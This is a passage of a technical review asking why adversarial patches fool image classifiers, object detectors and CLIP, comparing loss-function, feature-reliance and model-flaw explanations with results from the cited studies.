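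Kumar and Agarwal's transfer results give a hint about patches themselves. The top class on VGG-16 was often neither the correct class nor the target. The patch may have covered part of the object in some of these cases, but extra evidence for the target can't explain the rest.

### Theories that blame the loss function

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) blame the cross-entropy loss for a wider range of errors. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, they argue that it leads networks to ignore most of the available evidence. Once a network has found one clue that predicts the label, using further clues hardly lowers the loss. The network then becomes "excessively invariant", meaning that the content of an image can change completely while the logits stay the same.

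To demonstrate this, they built a classifier that can run backward. It turns an image into the logits $z_s$ and a long list of leftover numbers $z_n$ that play no part in the classification. Together the two determine the image exactly. The researchers took the logits of one image and the leftovers of another and ran the network in reverse:

$$x_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$$

The new picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 ImageNet logits as the first. The network classified images reasonably well, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for VGG19. A gradient-based version of the attack gave roughly the same result on an ordinary ResNet-152.

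They then tested the role of the loss with handwritten digits that had an extra clue. In one version, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit, and in another, the type of background texture did. A ResNet trained with cross-entropy made no errors on the training images. When they removed the pixel, it got 73.8% of the test images wrong, and when they paired textures with digits at random, it got 87.8% wrong. A network that used only the background would be wrong about 90% of the time, so the ResNet barely used the digit itself.

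In the texture test, as in a patch attack, a misleading clue overrides an object in plain view. But there are two big differences: the texture fills the whole background, and the network had learned during training that texture predicts the class, whereas it was never trained on anything like a toaster patch.

Jacobsen and colleagues also tried another loss. They added a second classifier that predicts the label from the leftovers, and trained the main network to make it fail, so that all the information about the class has to go into the logits. On the reversible network, the error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. This is good evidence that the loss contributes to the problem, since the architecture stayed the same. But they didn't test patches, and a classifier that used all the evidence for the banana could still answer "toaster"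 if the patch supplied stronger evidence for a toaster.

Training on worst cases doesn't automatically fix excessive invariance either. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that networks trained to withstand even very small perturbations were more likely than undefended ones to miss a real change in content, such as a 3 altered into a 5.

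Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, blame the loss for a different reason, which is that it can put the boundary between two classes much too close to the training examples. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is called the margin. In an invented case with one example per class, at (11, 1) and (9, 1), the second number, $x_2$, is the same for both and so carries no information about the class. The vertical line $x_1 = 10$ gives the largest margin, 1, but gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss converges to the boundary $x_1 - 5x_2 - 5 = 0$, which has a margin of only about 0.2. Gradient descent gives weight to $x_2$ because $x_2$ is always 1 in the training data, so its weight has the same effect there as adding to the constant term.

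Their theorem gives the general limit. If $\gamma$ is the best possible margin, $B$ the constant term (after a suitable scaling) and $\Delta_k$ the fixed values that all the examples share in the uninformative directions, then

$$\text{margin} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

In the example, $\gamma = 1$, $B = -5$ and $\Delta = 1$, so the margin is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.2. The margin can become smaller with more uninformative directions, and trained networks seem to have many. In a small network with 84 numbers in its next-to-last layer, the training images varied in only two directions under one training method and almost entirely within 20 directions under two others.

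Nar and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss on the differences between pairs of examples from opposite classes. They tested it on the airplane and horse images in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images was 94.65%, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy. For most images, an attacker could no longer find a small perturbation that fooled the classifier.

This theory probably matters less for patches. The margin determines how small a change can flip the answer, and a patch doesn't have to be a small change. Yu and colleagues found that by the last stage of ResNet-50, the change at the center of a patch was more than three times the usual length of a feature vector. A wider margin would make an attack harder but wouldn't rule it out. Nar and colleagues also write that poor margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss" and that other well-known losses will likely fail too, so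 their result isn't specific to the one-label objective.

### Object detectors give many answers

The one-label explanation can be tested on networks that give an image more than one label. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and classifies each box, and a segmentation network classifies each pixel. Brown and colleagues expected that such a network would classify a toaster patch as a toaster and that the patch would "not affect other portions of the image", so a detector should still draw a box around the banana.

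Lee and Kolter tested patches on YOLOv3, a detector that divides the image into a grid. Each cell predicts several boxes, with a score for whether each box contains an object and a probability for each class. They optimized a universal patch to raise the detector's loss on the real objects, so the patch had no target class. It covered between 4% and 8% of the image and could appear anywhere. YOLOv3's mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there, dropped from 55.4 to 13.8. In a live webcam feed, a printed copy stopped the detector from finding objects that the patch wasn't touching. The printed copy worked less well on distant objects and failed on some that the detector had found with high confidence.

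So a patch can affect detections elsewhere in the image even when the network gives many answers. But the prediction was about a targeted patch, and another result in the same paper fits it. An earlier method, DPatch, optimizes the patch as if it were the only object in the picture. When Lee and Kolter restricted DPatch to valid pixel values, precision fell only to 39.6, which they describe as marginally better than a random image. The detector often found the patch with high confidence and still found everything else. They suspect that the cell containing the patch dominates DPatch's loss, so suppressing the other boxes does little to improve that loss.

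Softmax makes a classifier's probabilities sum to one, so a patch that raises the toaster's score also lowers the banana's probability. A detector can report both objects, so an attacker who wants it to miss the banana has to optimize for that separately. The one-label argument implies roughly this difference, but giving separate answers does not make a model safe.

Mean average precision is an awkward measure here because false detections at the patch lower it even if the detector finds every real object. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) instead counted detections and compared each patched image with the same image containing a plain white square. A patch optimized to lower the scores for the presence of any object removed about 73.5% of YOLOv3's detections when placed at random positions. A patch optimized for one fixed position removed 95% there, but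 moving it by as little as one pixel cut this to about 18%. Moving a real object by one pixel would hardly stop a detector from finding it, so the fixed patch must have worked by some means other than looking like a very prominent object.

*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) shows that a patch can resemble the target class and also suppress correct answers. Its patches look like faces to people, and detectors identify them as faces, but they also drastically reduce the detection of real faces. A photograph of a real face pasted in the same way doesn't have this effect. The researchers attached the patches to real faces, so the experiment provides little evidence about objects elsewhere in the picture.

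### Why a patch in the corner can hide a distant object

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, investigated why a patch can affect the detection of objects it doesn't cover. They placed a patch covering less than 6% of the image in the top left corner and optimized it to make YOLOv2 miss one kind of object, such as trains. They excluded images where such an object overlapped the patch and ignored false detections at the patch. Average precision for the chosen class fell from 76.9 to 56.2. In a similar test that used a separate patch for each image, three controls had almost no effect: a white square, random noise and an object pasted from another photograph.

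They also made patches to get the detector to label the other objects in the picture as a target class. For each class they chose 500 images without it and counted a detection as correct if the detector put a box around a real object and gave it the target label. The score rose from 0 to 18.6. This is the most direct evidence against the prediction by Brown and colleagues, because a targeted patch changed the labels of objects it did not touch. However, each patch was designed to do this and was made for a single image.

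Saha and colleagues propose context as the cause. A detector uses an object's surroundings to recognize it, and the receptive fields of its last layers cover the whole image. To test this, they trained several versions of YOLOv2 and made new patches for each. The table shows average precision without and with a patch.

| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean images | Patched images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9 | 56.2 |
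| Filters of the last layers reduced to a single cell | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Penalty for evidence from outside an object's box | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Training images with objects pasted into the wrong surroundings | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Training on patched images, 30 steps per patch | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| Training on patched images, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.0 | 41.6 |

With smaller filters, each cell of the final grid depends on less of the image, and the patch had no effect, but ordinary accuracy fell sharply. The penalty on outside evidence removed almost half of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. The detector still gives many answers per image after either change, so the damage in the first row depends on how much of the image influences each answer. The same should apply to segmentation, where each pixel gets its own class but a patch within a pixel's receptive field can still affect that class.

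The last two rows show the effect of changing the objective itself. Training on patched images approximates the worst-case objective. At each step, the program optimizes a patch against the current network, then trains the network to give the right answer despite the patch. This didn't help, as it should have if the weakness persists only because patches are missing from training. The patch lowered the ordinary detector's score by 20.6 points, compared with 20.0 points for the version trained with 30 steps per patch and 22.5 points for the version trained with 2,000. Both retrained versions were also worse on clean images.

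I would be wrong to read this as a refutation of the averaging argument.

Optimizing patches is slow. The 2,000-step version ran for almost six days and still had low accuracy on clean images, which suggests that its training was far from complete. Thirty steps, however, may produce patches too weak for the network to learn much from. The result also comes from a detector, and a classifier might respond differently.

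### Classifiers with several labels

A multi-label classifier, which lists every class it finds in an image without drawing boxes, comes closest to the yes/no outputs in the banana example. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats multi-label classification as a series of separate yes/no decisions and points out that a patch can either add a wrong label or remove a correct one.

Their defense protects the decision about each class separately. It covers parts of the image with masks and checks whether the answer for that class changes. If the answer is correct under every pair of masks, no patch up to a certain size can change it, whatever the patch contains. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, the defended classifier had an average precision of 85.3% on clean images. The method guarantees at least 44.9% against a patch covering up to 2% of the image.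 Such a patch can therefore lower the defended classifier's average precision by at most 40.4 percentage points, and actual patches may lower it much less.

Part of that guarantee comes from deciding each label separately. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an image in which "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable to a patch in the bottom left corner and "people" to one near the top. A single patch can't be in both places, so at least one label remains correct. Accounting for this raised the guaranteed precision from 41.8% to 44.9%.

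However, yes/no outputs remove only the competition that softmax creates in the last step, not the competition inside the network. If a patch adds a vector $\mathbf{d}$ to the averaged features $\mathbf{h}$, the banana's logit changes by $\mathbf{w}_{\text{banana}}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, and it stays near 8 only if that product is close to zero. In a vision transformer, the patch may also draw attention away from the banana before the network computes any logits.

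### CLIP and contrastive training

CLIP is a model that learned to match images with text instead of with one class label each. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes its training data as 400 million pairs of images and texts. A caption can mention both the banana and the notebook. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the class whose sentence is most similar.

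Its training still makes candidates compete. For an image vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ and its caption $\mathbf{t}_i$ in a batch, the image half of the contrastive loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_j/\tau}}$$

where all vectors have length 1 and $\tau$ is a constant that the model learns. This is cross-entropy with a softmax over captions instead of classes. CLIP therefore drops the single-label data and keeps the competition.

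CLIP is still highly vulnerable to patches. In *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 captioned photographs to optimize universal patches that covered 3% of the image, always in the bottom right corner. They then tested the patches on ImageNet, which they hadn't used in the optimization. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 0.1% for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, from 57.5% to 1.7% for ViT-B/32 and from 69.7% to 0.6% for ViT-L/14. A patch can evidently work on a model that wasn't trained with one label per image, although these patches had no target class and so didn't have to produce a particular wrong answer.

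In the same experiments, the patches did more than raise one wrong class. If they had only done that, a correct class ranked first would have dropped to second and stayed among the top five. The patch by Zheng and colleagues reduced the share of ImageNet images with the correct class in ViT-B/16's top five from 86.7% to 0.5%. This was expected, because their method explicitly pushes each image past ten wrong captions. But AdvCLIP, an earlier method that works differently, also reduced the share to 14.8%. These patches must either weaken the match with the correct class or strengthen the match with many wrong ones. With either patch, a classifier that could give five answers would still have missed the correct one on most images.

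## The feature-reliance explanation: the patch contains patterns the classifier uses

According to the feature-reliance explanation, a network learns from its training photographs to associate certain patterns with the label "toaster", and a patch contains those patterns in concentrated form. The network therefore responds to the patch much as it does to a real toaster. Its answer looks absurd only because people rely on different evidence to identify objects.

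Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the best-known case for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, though they studied small perturbations rather than patches. They argue that training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any signal that predicts the label. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to critics by distinguishing two reasons a network may be sensitive to a pattern. If the pattern is useless for classifying new images, better training should remove the weakness. But the network may rely on the pattern because it does help with new images, in which case an attacker can exploit even a network without bugs.

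### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with a label $y$ of +1 for "toaster", say, and −1 for everything else. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

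A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives when an attacker changes every image in the worst permitted way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make to image $x$. A non-robust feature is useful, meaning that it correlates with the label, but the attacker can reverse that correlation. The simplified classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum, $b + \sum_f w_f f(x)$. Ordinary training sets the weights by usefulness alone, so it does not favor robust features.

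Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the second condition for a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, $f(x) = \mathbf{a}\cdot x/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\mathbf{a}\cdot x$ over the data. If the attacker can move the image by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the worst-case correlation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|}{\sigma}$$

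Suppose $\mathbf{a}$ has length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If a feature has a correlation of 0.6 and a $\sigma$ of 5, the attacker can lower the correlation only to 0.5, so the feature is robust. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the attacker can shift the feature by five standard deviations, and the correlation falls to −4.4. Fragile features are therefore those that vary little from one photograph to the next, because a tiny change in the pixels is large relative to $\sigma$.

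Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs and found none among the main directions in which the images vary. High-frequency detail was less robust than coarse patterns but also less useful. However, adding up many weak, non-robust directions produced a feature that was useful but non-robust.

### Filtering the training data

No one can list the features of a deep network and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used one network to filter the training data for another. They began with a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed at each step to raise the loss. Such a network relies mainly on robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until the network's last feature vector $g$ came out nearly the same:

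$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The new image $x_r$ kept the label of $x$ and contained what the robust network had used in $x$. The rest came from an image unrelated to the label. A second set, made the same way with an ordinary ResNet-50, served as a control. The researchers then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on the original test images. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under perturbations of total length up to 0.25 or 0.5, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

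| Training | Clean | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that ordinary training can produce a partly robust network if the data contain mostly robust features, so the weakness can't come from the training method alone. But the gain is modest, and it is smaller under stronger attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a set of such attacks. Their network kept 18.9% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5, and only a few percent against perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

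### Training on wrong labels

A second experiment tests more directly whether small perturbations carry real evidence for the wrong class.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a wrong class, such as "frog".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary ResNet-50 classify the dog as a frog. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, which is about 1% of the brightness range for a typical pixel value.
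3. Label the image "frog".
4. Train a new network on nothing but such images, then test it on clean photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. If the perturbations only exploited a quirk of the first network, the second network should learn nothing that helps it recognize real frogs.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong class for each image at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule, always using the next class on the list, in the other. The fixed rule makes the test harder because images that look like dogs are always labeled "frog" in training, and a network that learns this association will misclassify real dogs. The table gives accuracy on clean, correctly labeled test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird".

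| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to judge because guessing gets 10% there, whereas dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes behind Restricted ImageNet. With the fixed rule, the new CIFAR-10 network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the class that rule assigned to the visible object only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the nearly invisible perturbations than from the visible objects.

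A control supports this reading. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, which they rarely fooled, the new network gave the true class 5.8% of the time and followed the visible object 65.5% of the time. Wrong labels alone therefore don't produce the effect.

The explanation also predicts that attacks should transfer between networks that have learned similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label images made with ResNet-50. Consistent with the prediction, the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on ResNet-50 when they were trained normally.

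Similar features also appear in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label version on five medical image datasets, and accuracy was well above chance on all of them. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, accuracy was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing.

### Did robust features leak into the training set?

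*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a weakness in the random-label results. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages 0 in both label groups before the attack. Afterward, it averages 0.1 in images labeled "cat" and −0.1 in images labeled "dog". A new network could learn from this small difference and do well on real cats and dogs without using any non-robust features.

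Goh trained a new linear classifier on the random-label data, using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier. It classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Goh describes this as 23.5% "out of 88%", but 88% matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues got 63.3%. Guessing would get 10%, so leakage explains about a quarter of that network's accuracy above chance. This is a minimum, because a deep network might extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can.

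On the fixed-label data, the same test gave 6.8%, worse than guessing. In the cat and dog example, images labeled "cat" would be dogs with an average of −0.9, so the robust feature still points the wrong way. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-label version partly for this reason, and Goh agreed that it provides stronger evidence. The 43.7% is therefore the number to rely on. The medical experiments used only random labels, so leakage may have inflated their results.

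Goh also objects that a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. An attacker could reverse this contaminated feature by changing only its useless part, which would add no evidence for the wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that the fixed-label experiment largely rules it out. If the perturbations had changed only useless components, the new network would have learned to associate the useful components with the wrong labels and failed on clean images.

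### Can wrong labels teach a network by themselves?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then took the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labeled them with its wrong answers, and trained a new ResNet-18 on those alone. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set.

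In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant this kind of distillation. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on that wrong label learns the same association, which helps on the test because many real frogs do sit on green backgrounds. Copying the first network's associations wouldn't help if they were useless on real images. Engstrom and colleagues also cite Nakkiran's perturbations, which were designed not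 to transfer between networks. These fool a network, but a new network learns almost nothing from them.

The two experiments also differ in their labels. Wallace used the first network's own answers, which carried information about that network. Ilyas and colleagues used labels that were random or followed a fixed rule. These carried no such information, so whatever the new network learned about the first one must have come through the perturbations. Wallace's result still shows that a network can learn useful features from data that look meaningless, and that success in such a test doesn't reveal what the features are.

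### Useful to which networks?

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful in general or only to classifiers trained on labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the filtering method and trained networks on each without labels, teaching them to match altered views of the same image, fill in missing parts or remove noise. They then added a linear classifier to each network and compared its accuracy with that of a linear classifier added to a network trained the same way on ordinary images.

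The ratio was at least 0.791 for robust features under every method, including ordinary training with labels, but fell as low as 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 under ordinary training but only 0.141 under noise removal. Attacks likewise transferred well between different designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than "real features".

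That conclusion depends on what "real" means. A feature can be useless for filling in missing parts of a picture and still predict the label "toaster", and the classifiers in most patch experiments learned from labels. In 2019 Engstrom and colleagues had already denied that every model must learn a dataset's useful, non-robust features, or that the dataset alone causes the weakness. So the result doesn't refute the claim that perturbations supply evidence the classifier uses, but it makes that evidence harder to regard as a general property of the images and limits how far perturbations should transfer.

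Some work suggests that non-robust features are less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes a classifier that could use only non-robust features but still did well above chance on images where only robust features were useful. The paper proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of the same patterns that robust features capture. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) goes further, arguing that the perturbations themselves contain features people can identify.

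### Texture, parts and shortcuts

In a version of the feature-reliance explanation that suits patches better, classifiers recognize objects largely by local texture and parts. A sticker can then contain enough toaster-like texture and parts for the classifier to label the image "toaster", even if it doesn't show a whole toaster.

The classic evidence is a 2019 study in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. People tended to name the shape, while convolutional networks tended to name the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticizes this study. Also in 2019, Brendel and Bethge built BagNets, which add up evidence for each class from small regions of the image, regardless of how the regions are arranged. They still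 classified ImageNet photographs surprisingly well.

Reliance on texture is a form of shortcut learning, in which a network uses a cue that predicts the label in its training data but isn't what people mean by the class. The background textures that misled Jacobsen and colleagues' network were also a shortcut. A shortcut can be robust and visible to people. If shiny curved metal nearly always belonged to toasters in the training photographs, a network could classify images as toasters from the metal alone with almost no loss of accuracy in training.

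Burgert and colleagues doubt that the experiment with mixed pictures measured reliance on texture. The "texture" also included color and pieces of shape, and it filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the competing shape. People answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

Their test removed one kind of cue at a time. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles to destroy the overall shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to destroy local shape as well. To remove much of the texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered versions of 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 broad classes. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

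| Viewer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Smoothing the texture did little harm to the basic ResNet-50, but breaking up small parts did a great deal. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Reliance on local shape fits the success of patches at least as well as a bias toward texture does. The tiles in the 3-by-3 shuffle are about 75 pixels wide, so the network depends very little on how parts of that size fit together. The tiles in the 6-by-6 shuffle are about 37 pixels wide, and shuffling at that size removes much of the evidence the network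 uses. The 50-pixel patches of Pintor and colleagues fall in between, large enough to hold a part that the network could recognize without the rest of the object.

The shuffles also create artificial edges between tiles, which may themselves confuse a network. The researchers chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which probably inflates the results for networks of that kind.

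Modern training has clearly reduced the dependence on small parts, though not in every design, as EfficientNet shows. This 2025 study tested older networks, so it is only indirect evidence about models released in 2026. Using cues more as people do doesn't seem to be enough to protect a model. CLIP came closest to the human results, but the patches of Zheng and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several versions of CLIP almost to zero.

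### Patches made of texture

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, tested the texture idea on actual patches. They built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To obtain them, they ran training photographs of the class through VGG19, masked the regions that mattered little to its answer, and computed Gram matrices from the remaining features. With $\mathbf{f}_i$ for the feature vector at location $i$, a Gram matrix is

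$$G = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\, \mathbf{f}_i^{\top}$$

A Gram matrix records which features occur together in an image, but not where. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the noise had the Gram matrices typical of the class.

The attack pasted up to ten square pieces of these textures onto a photograph, each covering 4% of the image. A program trained by trial and error chose the texture, the piece and the position, using only the attacked network's output probabilities. The test used 1,000 photographs, each with an assigned target class, and four networks other than VGG19. The textured patches produced the target class on 99.7% to 99.9% of the photographs while covering about 10% of the image on average. Single-color patches, which the program could also resize and recolor, produced it on only about 27%, although they covered about 17% of the image.

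When any wrong answer counted as a success, single-color patches covering about 5% of the image reduced the accuracy of all four networks to zero. Yang and colleagues explain the contrast with targeted attacks by saying that a plain patch can only remove information, whereas forcing a particular class requires adding some. This is good evidence that a targeted patch has to contain something the network associates with the target.

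This result is weaker evidence that the textures worked because they belonged to the target class. The experiment compared them with plain colors, but textures from unrelated classes, placed with equal care, would have been a better control. The program also needed about 8,600 trials per photograph on ResNet-50, so part of the success comes from the search. The textures were optimized against VGG19's features, so they may contain quirks of that network as well as the look of the objects, though those quirks could explain the success only if they also worked on four other network designs.

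Yang and colleagues expected a network trained to ignore texture to resist the attack. They tested one trained on pictures with randomly replaced textures, but the attack succeeded on 100% of the photographs. This may be because Gram matrices preserve small pieces of shape as well as surface detail, as Burgert and colleagues noted of the earlier mixed pictures. A network that ignores surfaces may still respond to those shapes.

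### How much of the theory applies to patches

Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features by the effect of small perturbations, but a patch is a much larger change. If a patch of 50 by 50 pixels changes each of its 7,500 color values by half the possible range, the change has a length of $0.5\sqrt{7500}$, or about 43. That is about 14 times the limit of 3 that they used on Restricted ImageNet.

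Goh's formula can be applied to a feature with a correlation of 0.8 and a $\sigma$ of 5, whose weights have a total length of 1 and are spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A small perturbation of length 3 lowers the correlation to 0.2, which is still positive, so the feature counts as robust. A patch that covers 5% of the weights can shift the feature by 1.9 standard deviations, which lowers the correlation to −1.1. If the weights were concentrated under the patch, the shift would be 8.7 standard deviations. An attacker with a patch can therefore exploit features that are robust by the definition Ilyas and colleagues use. Calling these features "non-robust" because a patch can reverse them would make the term too broad to explain anything.

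Yang and colleagues' attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-152 supports this. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features, and the model kept 45.5% accuracy after 100 steps of a small-perturbation attack, compared with 61.6% on clean images. The textured patches still produced the target class on 94.6% of the photographs, though they had to cover somewhat more of the image, 13.4% on average.

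The way attackers optimize universal patches should also select against fragile patterns. Brown and colleagues rotated, resized and moved their patch at every optimization step, and fine detail doesn't survive much shrinking. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) shows how fragile naturally occurring non-robust patterns can be. The researchers collected 2,140 unaltered ImageNet photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of them from this group. When the researchers transplanted the fine detail of such photographs into others, the wrong class transferred in only 0.17% of cases. A universal patch, by contrast, has to make the classifier output the patch's target class in almost any scene.

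This contrast is suggestive, but no attacker designed those natural patterns to carry over. Small perturbations can also be universal, and Ilyas and colleagues count such patterns as non-robust features. A pattern can also survive rotation without being meaningful to people, so a patch could consist of patterns that are sturdy and useful to the network but unrecognizable.

The wrong-label experiment is hard to repeat with patches. If every training image labeled "toaster" carried the same sticker, a new network could learn the label just by spotting the sticker. If it then failed to recognize real toasters, we could not infer anything about what the sticker contained. Avoiding this problem would require a different patch for each image, which is a different kind of attack.

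However, the central claim that classifiers use whatever features predict the label doesn't depend on those features being fragile. It applies to large patterns as well as faint ones, as does the argument that shared features make attacks transfer. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) builds on the same idea, using optimized patterns to look for real-world features that a network confuses, which can lead to copy/paste attacks with natural images.

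The claim may also explain why an optimized patch beats a photograph of a toaster. In the weighted sum of Ilyas and colleagues, a single feature can contribute any amount. If a toaster feature averages 1 standard deviation above normal in photographs of toasters, and a patch drives it to 10, the patch provides ten times the usual evidence from that feature. The long feature vectors that Yu and colleagues measured fit this account. But ordinary photographs hardly ever produce a value of 10, so a correlation learned from them doesn't establish what such a value means. The pattern may be real evidence at low values, while the network's response to such an extreme value is an error that training had no chance to correct.

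## The model-flaw explanation: errors of a particular network and overlapping features

Two networks trained on the same photographs end up with different weights, and each makes some mistakes that the other doesn't. According to the model-flaw explanation, an attack exploits such mistakes, so the pattern that makes a network output "toaster" need not have anything to do with the toasters in the training photographs. In the superposition version, overlaps between stored features can cause the same error in many networks. Tests of both versions on image classifiers used only small perturbations.

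### Perturbations that fool only one network

The usual attack follows the gradient toward the target class, which may add real evidence for that class to the image. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives the example of making a classifier label a dog as an airplane. Airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so following the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, and other networks will respond to the blue too.

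Nakkiran looked for perturbations without such evidence. The attacked network $f$ was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, learned the same task from different random starting weights. With $t$ for the target class and $y$ for the correct one, the attack minimizes

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term is small when $f$ outputs the target class, and the second is small when the other ten networks still output the correct class. Making the picture bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack favors changes that affect only $f$.

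Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a new ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack. The table shows how often each network output the target class.

| Attack | Attacked network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% |
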